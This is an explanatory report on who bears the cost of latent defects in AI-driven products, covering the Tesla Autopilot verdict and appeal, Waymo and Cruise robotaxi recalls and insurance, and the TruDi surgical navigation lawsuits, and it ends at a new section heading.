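| As the jury awarded | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m | 1.88 |

Tesla also wants the court to cut the estimate of the harm from $129m to $69m, which would nearly halve the compensatory damages it owes without changing its share of the blame.

The 0.33 figure is the most relevant one for a latent defect, because a company that did not know of a fault will seldom have shown conscious disregard for it, and so will seldom owe punitive damages. Requiring conscious disregard could even reward a maker for not looking. At 0.33, the maker in the low-sun example would have no financial reason to search.

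### Who bears the driver's 67%

McGee's share of the $129m is $86.4m, but the verdict does not require him to pay it, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Under the judgment, Tesla is liable only for its own 33%, so it does not have to pay McGee's share either. The victims therefore bear whatever his settlement did not cover.

Suppose the driver had paid the plaintiffs $5m. Without punitive damages, they would collect $47.6m and bear the other $81.4m of the loss themselves. Under joint and several liability, they could have collected that $81.4m from Tesla, which would then have borne nearly all of the loss even without punitive damages. In practice, the $200m in punitive damages covers that amount because it goes to the plaintiffs, although the jury awarded it for a different purpose.

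An injured driver would recover much less. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver who was 67% to blame would collect nothing. If McGee had suffered injuries worth $70m, like Angulo's, he would have collected $23.1m in a state with purely proportional rules. In a state with a 50% bar, he would have collected nothing, and *s* would have been zero.

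The bar also means that a small difference in blame can be worth a lot of money. A driver who is 49% responsible for a $70m injury collects $35.7m, but at 50% he collects nothing. Tesla therefore has much to gain from persuading juries that the driver was mostly at fault, even when it cannot persuade them that its system was sound.

### The dispute over the crash data

The plaintiffs needed the car's records to show what it had detected. Cummings told a Bloomberg podcast in August 2025 that the files showed a deletion, that Tesla had tried to withhold the data, and that a digital forensics specialist for the plaintiffs had recovered it. She called the company's conduct a cover-up that "bordered on criminal". The plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt".

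Tesla denied any cover-up. In its motion, it said the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data was neither deleted nor corrupted. It also said that the judge, Beth Bloom, had found before the trial that there was no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. Tesla argued that its conduct after the crash could not show that the car was defective beforehand. Bloom agreed that the data dispute had no bearing on punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs use it to argue that Tesla was liable. Tesla wants a new trial partly because it believes this evidence inflamed the jury. Cummings gave that claim some support when she said she thought the jurors had awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up.

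Bloom seems to have taken a harsher view of Tesla's conduct after the verdict. In October 2025 she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over crash data it had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The sanction weakens Tesla's reliance on her earlier finding, but it does not settle whether the jury should have heard the evidence.

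Without the recovered records, the plaintiffs would have struggled to prove that the car had detected the Tahoe, and Tesla might have paid much less. British insurers fear that they too will have trouble getting data from manufacturers.

### The appeal

Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858).

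Tesla's most useful precedent on punitive damages is *Tesla v. Banner*, which also concerned a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. Capriel (2025), in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, reported that a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages because the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury. Before the Miami trial, Bloom distinguished *Banner* on the ground that its record appeared to lack evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers, that other makers had been able to avoid them, and that Tesla could have fixed the defect. Tesla replies that the widow offered much the same evidence.

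Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argued that punitive damages are unwarranted when a maker met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

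Business groups and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association joined the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The association represents both motor and business insurers, whose interests in such a case can differ. Moving more of the cost of a crash to the carmaker helps motor insurers but hurts companies that insure manufacturers.

Florida's legislature could also change the rules for later cases. Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee on 13 March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again. The appeal was pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's web page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), and no decision appears to have followed by early December.

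### Deterrence against innovation

The plaintiffs asked for an award large enough to change Tesla's behaviour. According to Tesla, their lawyer said in closing that Musk knew drivers often ignored the warnings but did nothing about it, and urged the jury to give the company a wake-up call. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not chosen to rely on Autopilot and could not make it safer. Tesla could restrict where Autopilot worked or lock out inattentive drivers for longer. If the company expects to pay for a third of the harm, it has a financial reason to make only those changes that cost less than a third of the harm they prevent.

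In many crashes Tesla pays less than that, because nobody sues, the driver's fault bars the claim, or the evidence never emerges. A large award in one case can offset the cases in which Tesla pays nothing. If Tesla paid 1.88 times the harm in slightly more than half of equally serious crashes and nothing in the rest, it would bear the full cost on average. If it paid that much in only one crash in ten, it would bear about 19% of the cost. On this view, even the full $200m may deter too little. Electrek argues that a cap of three times compensatory damages would badly weaken one of the few things that make it costly for Tesla to oversell its systems.

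Tesla and its supporters reply that driver assistance makes most drivers safer, and that the verdict punishes the company for offering it. The Chamber of Commerce says the jury reasoned that because the car had some safety technology, it should have had more. A maker could avoid such claims by leaving the technology out, and the people it would have saved would never appear in court. More technology can also create dangers. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for no reason and may be hit from behind.

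They also argue that the law should hold responsible the person best able to prevent the crash, and that McGee could have prevented it by looking up. If makers have to pay for their customers' extreme recklessness, they become insurers, and careful buyers pay for reckless ones through higher prices. Large and unpredictable punitive awards also make it riskier to sell anything new.

The objection about innovation is more persuasive for emergency braking, where a more sensitive system might cause crashes of its own, than for the geofence and the lockout. Neither of those would have stopped attentive drivers from using Autopilot on the highways for which Tesla recommended it. The deterrence argument depends on the assumption that those changes would have worked, and the experts could not be sure that McGee would have driven any better without Autopilot. His responsibility reduces the compensation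 Tesla owes by two-thirds. The dispute over the cap is mainly about whether it should also reduce the punishment.

### Why most cases settle

The verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal accident involving Autopilot. Many similar cases had ended in dismissal or settlement before trial, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs in this case had offered to settle for $60m, but Tesla refused.

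Leaving aside legal costs, and given that a loss turned out to cost $242.6m, refusing the $60m offer made financial sense only if Tesla thought its chance of losing was below about 25%. With punitive damages capped at $127.7m, the threshold would have been about 35%. Without punitive damages, a loss would have cost $42.6m, so accepting $60m would not have made financial sense even if Tesla had been certain to lose. The threat of punitive damages can therefore raise what a maker pays to settle a case before it reaches a jury.

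Tesla has since settled other cases, including the Arizona suit over Johna Story's death. In September 2026 it settled one over Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in California in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire engine at 70mph. His family said Tesla's publicity had led him to believe the car would drive itself, and Tesla answered that he had ignored its warnings. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge had called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and cleared the way for a trial. A jury might have put much of the blame on him because he was the driver, but it would also have heard Musk's statements about Autopilot. The terms of both settlements are confidential.

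## One company as maker, operator and payer: Waymo and Cruise robotaxis

The Miami jury put two-thirds of the blame on a driver. A robotaxi has no driver, and the company that writes its software usually runs the service too. This is true of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, and was true of Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, until its robotaxi service ended. Because such a company is both maker and deployer, it cannot answer an injured person's claim by blaming a customer for misusing the software or a separate developer for defects in it. The maker's share *s* should therefore be close to 1, apart from harm nobody claims for, blame that falls on other road users, and losses that insurers absorb.

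### What insurance leaves with the company

California requires companies that test or deploy driverless cars to show that they can pay $5m in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own money (self-insurance). The terms of Waymo's policies do not appear to be public, so this section uses a hypothetical policy.

Suppose a robotaxi company bears the first $1m of each claim and its insurer pays the next $9m. If the first $1m is a deductible, the insurer typically pays the victim and then bills the company, whereas under a self-insured retention the company handles and pays that part itself. Either way, 40 dented cars at $5,000 each cost the company $200,000, and *s* is 1. A crash that causes $8m of injuries costs it $1m, so *s* falls to 0.125 unless the insurer raises the company's premiums afterwards.

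When one hidden fault causes several crashes, the company's share of the cost depends on whether the policy treats them as one event or several. If the fault causes five $8m crashes and the policy treats each as a separate event, the company pays $5m of the $40m. If the policy treats them as a single event, the insurer pays only $9m and the company pays the remaining $31m, which raises *s* to 0.775.

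The insurer cannot sue the maker, as the courier's insurer did, because the maker is its own policyholder, and an insurer generally has no right of subrogation against its policyholder. It could pursue the supplier of a faulty brake or sensor. For a fault in the company's own software, it can only charge higher premiums in future, and it has no claims history to help it price a defect that has not yet caused a crash. California also bars insurers from covering punitive damages, so the company would have to pay those itself.

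Partners have complicated this only a little so far. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber dispatches Waymo's cars and manages their cleaning and repair, and contractors run depots in some other cities. If a contractor left a sensor dirty, Waymo might recover part of the loss from it. If the software failed and a passenger sued a partner, the partner would probably seek an indemnity from Waymo, though the contracts are confidential. Waymo's recall filings show that it has kept ownership of the cars. If it licensed its software to fleets that owned their cars, it could share the blame with a separate deployer, and the chain would look more like the courier's. Britain's licensing scheme allows either arrangement.

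### Eight recalls in under three years

In a software recall, a company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and usually fixes it remotely. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists the summer 2026 recall over freeway construction zones as Waymo's sixth. Two more followed in November. The dates and causes below come mainly from Waymo's own filings.

| Recall filed | Fault | How it came to light | Response and later record |
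|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Misjudged the path of a towed truck | Two cars hit the same truck minutes apart | Updated by January 2024 |
| June 2024 | Hit a utility pole | One crash in Phoenix | Updated within weeks |
| May 2025 | Hit gates and chains | Internal review, then an NHTSA inquiry | Updated by December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | Field monitoring, citations and public reports | Updated in November 2025; more incidents followed |
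| May 2026 | Entered flooded roads | One empty car | Restricted the same day; final fix still in development in May |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Six entries in Phoenix, then seven near San Francisco | Updated in June; similar entries from October |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Eleven entries in six weeks | Left freeways; no final fix by late November |
| November 2026 | Mishandled police hand signals | One collision | Updated before the filing |

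Waymo was slowest to fix the problem of its cars hitting gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions, none of which injured anyone. The first was in December 2022, and the whole fleet did not have the fix until two years later. Waymo said it was already working on the problem when NHTSA began asking about it. Waymo responded faster to the flooded road, where a car could lose control. It restricted its fleet on the day of the first event, 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

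### The stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo also programs its cars not to obstruct buses. These two rules came into conflict after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then determine that it was in the way and drive on.

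Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its field monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after public reports of violations, so outside pressure may have sped up Waymo's work. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

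The Austin school district, which had documented 19 violations, wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. In an NHTSA email on 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would do so. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, announced the recall in early December and said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better", according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

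The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also describes five human-driven vehicles passing the same bus that morning. The update may have fixed the original software fault but left a different one in how Waymo used remote staff.

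In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted...* (2026).

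### The closed freeway lanes

In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving there until it had made operational changes. On 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The software had either missed the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet four days later.

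Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded eight more entries into closed lanes. It released an update on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The next day, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), another car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

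California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars on 19 November and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). None of the eleven entries had caused a collision or an injury, so Waymo probably owed no damages for them, but it lost all its freeway service.

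### What the insurance claims show

Waymo has a good overall crash record despite its recalls. In December 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published a study comparing liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

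Waymo employees co-wrote the study. One of them, Tilia Gode, the company's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims were "not a perfect metric" because insurers pay for reasons other than responsibility. The bodily injury result also rests on only two claims, where the researchers would have expected about 26 from human drivers.

A more independent study, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by motor insurers, found a similar pattern across about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher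 than for human drivers. The institute had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. Other robotaxi companies did not supply theirs, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of this kind can cover only operators that supply mileage figures.

These figures are weak evidence about rare hidden faults, though they are good evidence about common crashes. If a fault kills one person every 100 million miles on average, there is a 78% chance that it kills nobody in 25.3 million miles. Even over the 200 million miles that Waymo had driven by February 2026, the chance is about 14%. Software updates add to the problem because each release can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed. Waymo's cars drove roughly 18 million miles between the wide release of the software with the school-bus fault and the end of the update. The fault caused no collisions in that time, so it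 would not have appeared in the claims data.

### Cruise's crash and what it cost

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7mph while her legs were visible to one of its cameras. The pull-over manoeuvre was a latent defect, and Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month so that they would remain stopped after such a crash.

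Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They played the video at meetings with regulators, but a poor internet connection interrupted it at several, and nobody pointed out the dragging. Cruise also left it out of written reports to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

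Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian, which Fortune put at between $8m and $12m, was modest for a company of GM's size. The driver who fled was also to blame, but California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, so Cruise could have had to pay the driver's share of those losses as well as its own.

Cruise paid $1.5m to NHTSA, $500,000 in a federal criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. These penalties, about $2.1m in total, were for what Cruise told the authorities, not for the crash itself. Losing its permits and the public's trust cost Cruise far more. It halted driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about 900 jobs, a quarter of its workforce.

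In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10bn on Cruise. Not all of that can be attributed to the crash, because Cruise had already been losing billions and GM blamed the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. GM expected the closure to save more than $1bn a year, so even a $12m settlement equalled less than five days of savings. If the crash brought the closure forward at all, its commercial cost was probably much larger than the liability.

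### Did bearing the cost make them search?

In the earlier search model, a maker with *s* = 1 paid for the search and one with *s* = 0.4 did not. Waymo's behaviour fits that prediction in some respects. It monitors its cars in service, has issued an urgent fix outside its normal release schedule, and has recalled software that had caused no injuries. When one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day.

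But owning the fleet also makes it cheaper to search for faults, because Waymo does not have to ask customers for data or persuade them to install an update. If the search in the model cost £500,000 instead of £2m, the maker would break even at *s* = 0.2, so the company with a share of 0.4 would also search. We therefore cannot tell from Waymo's record alone whether it looks for faults because it pays for them or because it can see them.

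Pressure from regulators is a third possible explanation for Waymo's quick response. Waymo needs permits to operate, and Cruise's experience showed how damaging it can be to lose them. US rules also require robotaxi companies to report many crashes, so hiding one is risky. The school-bus and freeway faults caused no collisions, so liability is a less likely reason for the quick response than regulators and the company's reputation.

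Cruise is the best evidence that a high *s* is not enough to ensure safety. It had the same short chain as Waymo and operated in the same city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco had 14 crashes per million miles, while Cruise's had 59 in its pilot and 64 in its later deployment. The samples are small, and the two fleets may have driven on different streets at different hours. But a fourfold gap between companies that bore a similar share of the cost suggests that money, engineering and management also matter a great deal.

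Outsiders can also learn little from the recalls about how well Waymo tests before release, because they see only the faults that reached the road, not those that testing caught. Even though Waymo pays for nearly all of the harm, the school-bus fault got through in a routine update, and the freeway fault returned within four months of its fix.

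## A surgical navigation system accused of misleading surgeons: TruDi

A fault in a surgical device can involve many more possible payers than a fault in Waymo's software, where Waymo bears almost all the cost. Two Texas patients who had strokes after sinus surgery say an AI-assisted navigation system called TruDi misled their surgeon. The loss could fall on the patients, their health insurers, the surgeon, the hospital, Acclarent (which sold the system), whoever designed it, or Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024. No court has yet decided whether TruDi was defective or caused either stroke.

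### What the machine learning does

The sinuses lie close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

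Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* describes the two new features, TruSeg and TruPath, which together identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

Most of the injury reports since then allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. A mislabelled artery could cause this, but so could a tracking fault unrelated to machine learning. The difference matters less in court than it might seem, because under strict product liability a fault in ordinary code counts as much as one in a trained model.

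### Eight reports before, at least 100 after

Before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received seven reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes.

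The rise in reports from about three a year to about 25 does not show that TruDi became more dangerous. If surgeons used it nine times as often, the risk in each operation may hardly have changed. The FDA also warns that its reports are often incomplete, that several may describe one incident, and that they cannot establish blame on their own. Integra told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong.

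Such reports are hard to interpret. For example, at least 16 alleged that AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

### The two lawsuits

Surgeon Marc Dean operated on Erin Ralph in Fort Worth on 23 June 2022, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). He inflated a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. After Ralph left the hospital, it became clear that she had suffered a stroke. She spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed a section of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot.

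Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation, also with Dean. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026) dates it to 19 May 2023. She alleges that a carotid artery "blew" and that she had a stroke the same day.

Fernihough also says Acclarent's president at the time, Jeff Hopkins, wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool". According to her complaint, Dean warned the company of unresolved problems, but Acclarent lowered its safety standards to rush the technology to market and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and a court order keeps Fernihough's supporting material private. The 80% goal is also hard to judge without knowing what Acclarent was measuring. It would be alarming if the software mislabelled one artery in five, but perhaps not if its suggested route differed from an expert's that often.

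Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra says there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries. Dean received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024. He has not commented, and his lawyer cited patient privacy and the litigation as the reasons. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026, and no judgment or public settlement appears to have followed.

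If Fernihough is right about the warning, Acclarent knew of at least some of the problems, so those were not latent defects. If she is wrong but TruDi did mislead Dean, the cases may concern a defect that nobody had found.

### From the patient to the surgeon and hospital

The patients bore the first losses. Health insurance may pay for emergency care, but it does not replace lost earnings or the use of an arm. The insurer can often claim repayment from any damages the patient later wins. Ralph's supporters raised money online for her and her family.

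A patient would normally seek compensation from the surgeon next. In Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, says she still believes physicians "bear the biggest risk" when AI contributes to an injury. Her company's policies do not exclude AI, but some insurers cover only uses of AI that the FDA has approved.

However, the patient must prove negligence to win against the surgeon, and a surgeon who reasonably trusted a wrong display may not have been negligent. Ralph's lawyer told a court that Dean, according to his own records, "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". In a January 2025 filing, her lawyers described Dean as a "nonparty", so she was not suing him in that case.

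Dean's conduct can still affect what the companies pay. Texas law generally lets defendants ask a jury to assign part of the blame to someone the patient has not sued. Each defendant then pays only its own percentage of the damages, but a defendant more than 50% responsible owes the full amount.

Suppose a patient's harm comes to $4m and the jury puts 40% of the blame on a surgeon she has not sued. If one company bears the other 60%, it owes the whole $4m, and the maker's share *s* is 1. If the jury instead divides that 60% equally between the designer and its AI supplier, each owes $1.2m. The patient bears the remaining $1.6m, and *s* for the two companies together is 0.6. The makers therefore pay 40% less for the same defect and injury when there are two of them.

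The hospital might also pay if it failed to vet the system or train its staff, and its contract with the vendor could shift some of the loss. Ralph also investigated the company that monitored her nerves during the operation. According to her lawyer, the company's representative testified that everything seemed to be working properly.

### Acclarent's defence that it only distributed TruDi

Acclarent says it neither designed nor manufactured TruDi. This could be a strong defence, because Texas law generally protects a seller that did not make the product. The exceptions include sellers that helped design it and sellers that actually knew of the defect. If Fernihough can prove her allegations about the accuracy goal and Dean's warning, they could help her establish both exceptions.

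Public records do not establish who made the system. An FDA recall notice lists Acclarent as "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer", which could mean either role. A Texas appeals judge described Ralph's device as "manufactured by Acclarent", but only as background to a dispute about evidence. Another company may have supplied the AI, since Acclarent's lawyer offered to identify the AI's supplier in a sworn statement.

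That dispute arose because Ralph wanted to question Acclarent and see its documents before deciding whether to sue. Her lawyer said they wanted to find out whether Acclarent's own engineers had redesigned the software, and who had checked that it was not guessing at the anatomy. A trial judge allowed the request, but the appeals court reversed that decision on 7 June 2024, two weeks before her deadline to sue. Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, wrote that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of the request outweighed the burden on Acclarent, given the information she already had and could get by agreement. Ralph then sued in Dallas County without the documents. Product liability cases are expensive, and a patient may have to start one before she knows which company made the part she suspects.

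If the distributor defence succeeds, the patient will not necessarily bear the loss, because Fernihough has sued several manufacturers as well as Acclarent and could still recover from them. A distributor that pays first may be able to recover from the manufacturer under Texas law or a contract.

### What the 2024 sale changes

Johnson & Johnson owned Acclarent when both operations took place. BioWorld reported that Integra agreed in December 2023 to buy Acclarent from Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, for $275m in cash and up to $5m more. When a buyer acquires a whole company, that company normally keeps its old liabilities. A judgment against Acclarent would therefore reduce its value to Integra, unless the purchase agreement required Ethicon to indemnify Integra for claims over operations performed before the sale.

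Buyers usually pay less for a company that faces known claims, so the seller bears some of the expected cost of those claims in advance. A defect that neither side knows about cannot lower the price. Without an indemnity, the buyer can end up paying for faults that the seller should have found. A company that expects to sell a product line soon may therefore have less reason to search it for faults.

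Integra LifeSciences did not name the TruDi suits among the cases it described in its accounts to 30 June 2026. It told investors that its legal matters were insured, otherwise indemnified or not expected to materially harm its financial condition. If an insurer or Johnson & Johnson pays, Integra may bear little of the cost.

### The surgeon as learned intermediary

Under the learned intermediary rule, a company that sells a device for doctors to use on patients generally has to warn the doctor, not the patient. The doctor then decides whether to use the device and what to tell the patient. Medical Economics expects the rule to leave much of the risk with physicians even if AI devices carry clearer labels.

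A patient who says the warning was inadequate must usually show that a better one would have changed the doctor's decision. Dean's alleged warning to Acclarent could therefore help either side. It would suggest that the company knew of a problem, but also that Dean knew of it and used TruDi anyway. His consulting fees complicate this because the rule depends on the doctor exercising independent judgment.

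The rule does not protect a company from claims that the design itself was defective. These claims matter most for latent defects, because a company cannot warn anyone about a fault it has not found. In Texas, the patient must show that a safer alternative design existed. One of the two suits calls the version of TruDi sold before 2021 "arguably safer", which makes it an obvious candidate.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, and her colleagues held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union. The surgeons generally accepted that they were ultimately responsible even when using AI, and most doubted that manufacturers would bear significant liability unless there was a clear defect.

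### When federal law blocks the claim

A patient with good evidence may still lose because of federal pre-emption. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from, or add to, the FDA's own. The Supreme Court counts the duties enforced through state injury claims as state requirements. Whether the bar applies depends largely on how the device reached the market.

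| Route to market | What the FDA does | State-law injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Reviews evidence that a high-risk device is safe and effective | Mostly blocked |
| De Novo | Classifies a new kind of lower-risk device and sets controls for it | Unsettled |
| 510(k) clearance | Checks that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Mostly allowed |

The first rule comes from *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst during an operation to open an artery. Crowell & Moring's *Medical Device Lawsuit Watch* (2008), written before the ruling, describes the argument of Donna Riegel, the patient's widow, that Congress had meant to override state regulation but not lawsuits. The Supreme Court disagreed, but patients can still sue if the maker broke a state rule that matches an FDA requirement. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996),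 the court had allowed claims over a device with 510(k) clearance because that review dealt mainly with equivalence rather than safety.

The FDA lists TruDi under a 510(k) number, so *Lohr* should help Ralph and Fernihough. That number dates from 2019, before Acclarent added the AI, but a later 510(k) clearance would probably leave the patients in the same position. Ralph's lawyer still feared that Acclarent would move her case to federal court and try to get it dismissed there.

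De Novo authorisation matters for AI because many new devices have no close equivalent already on sale. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), which did not directly involve AI, a federal court in Louisiana held that such authorisation could also pre-empt injury claims. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, but if they follow it, makers could gain much of the protection that *Riegel* gives without going through premarket approval.

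Pre-emption also limits an insurer's subrogation claim. If it bars the whole claim, the maker pays no damages and *s* is zero. The case for pre-emption is that an expert agency can weigh a device's risks against its benefits for all patients, whereas a jury sees only the patient who was hurt. That argument is weaker when the maker missed a defect, because the FDA may well have missed it too.

The FDA's ability to find such defects may also have declined. One of its units had about 40 AI scientists in early 2025, some of whom tried to "break" the models in devices under review. About 15 of the 40 then lost their jobs or chose to leave, according to current and former employees who spoke to Reuters. The health department says the agency still applies rigorous standards and is recruiting.

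### The 2023 recall

In September 2023, Acclarent told customers to stop using two models of TruDi curette, a scraping instrument, with certain versions of the navigation software. The display could show the tip of the curette in the wrong place. Acclarent said this might prolong surgery, cause a cerebrospinal fluid leak, impair a patient's vision or damage the base of the skull. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and the number of products as 141. Customers could use the curettes with the system again once they had new software.

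The recall shows that a change to TruDi's software could make the system display an instrument in the wrong place, which is close to what the patients allege. It gives little direct support to either patient's claim, because it concerns curettes and both lawsuits concern balloon procedures. The FDA does not mention AI, so the recall is also not evidence that machine learning caused the fault.

### Early recalls of AI devices

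In an August 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale looked at recalls of AI devices more broadly. They linked 60 FDA-authorised devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came less than a year after authorisation. Reuters reports that this was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The researchers also found that recalls were more common among devices without clinical validation, meaning evidence of how well they worked on real patients or their data.

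The early recalls suggest that more testing before release would have caught some of these faults. The link between recalls and a lack of validation does not prove this, because devices released without validation may differ in other ways. A recall also depends on somebody noticing the fault, so a maker that monitors its products closely may recall more of them than a careless one.

The FDA does not require makers to test most AI devices on patients. Makers can usually cite an earlier device instead, often one with no AI, says Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis. For these devices, the maker largely decides how hard to look for faults before release, and the prospect of paying injured patients is one of its few financial reasons to look harder.

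## Hospital licences for diagnostic AI: who indemnifies whom

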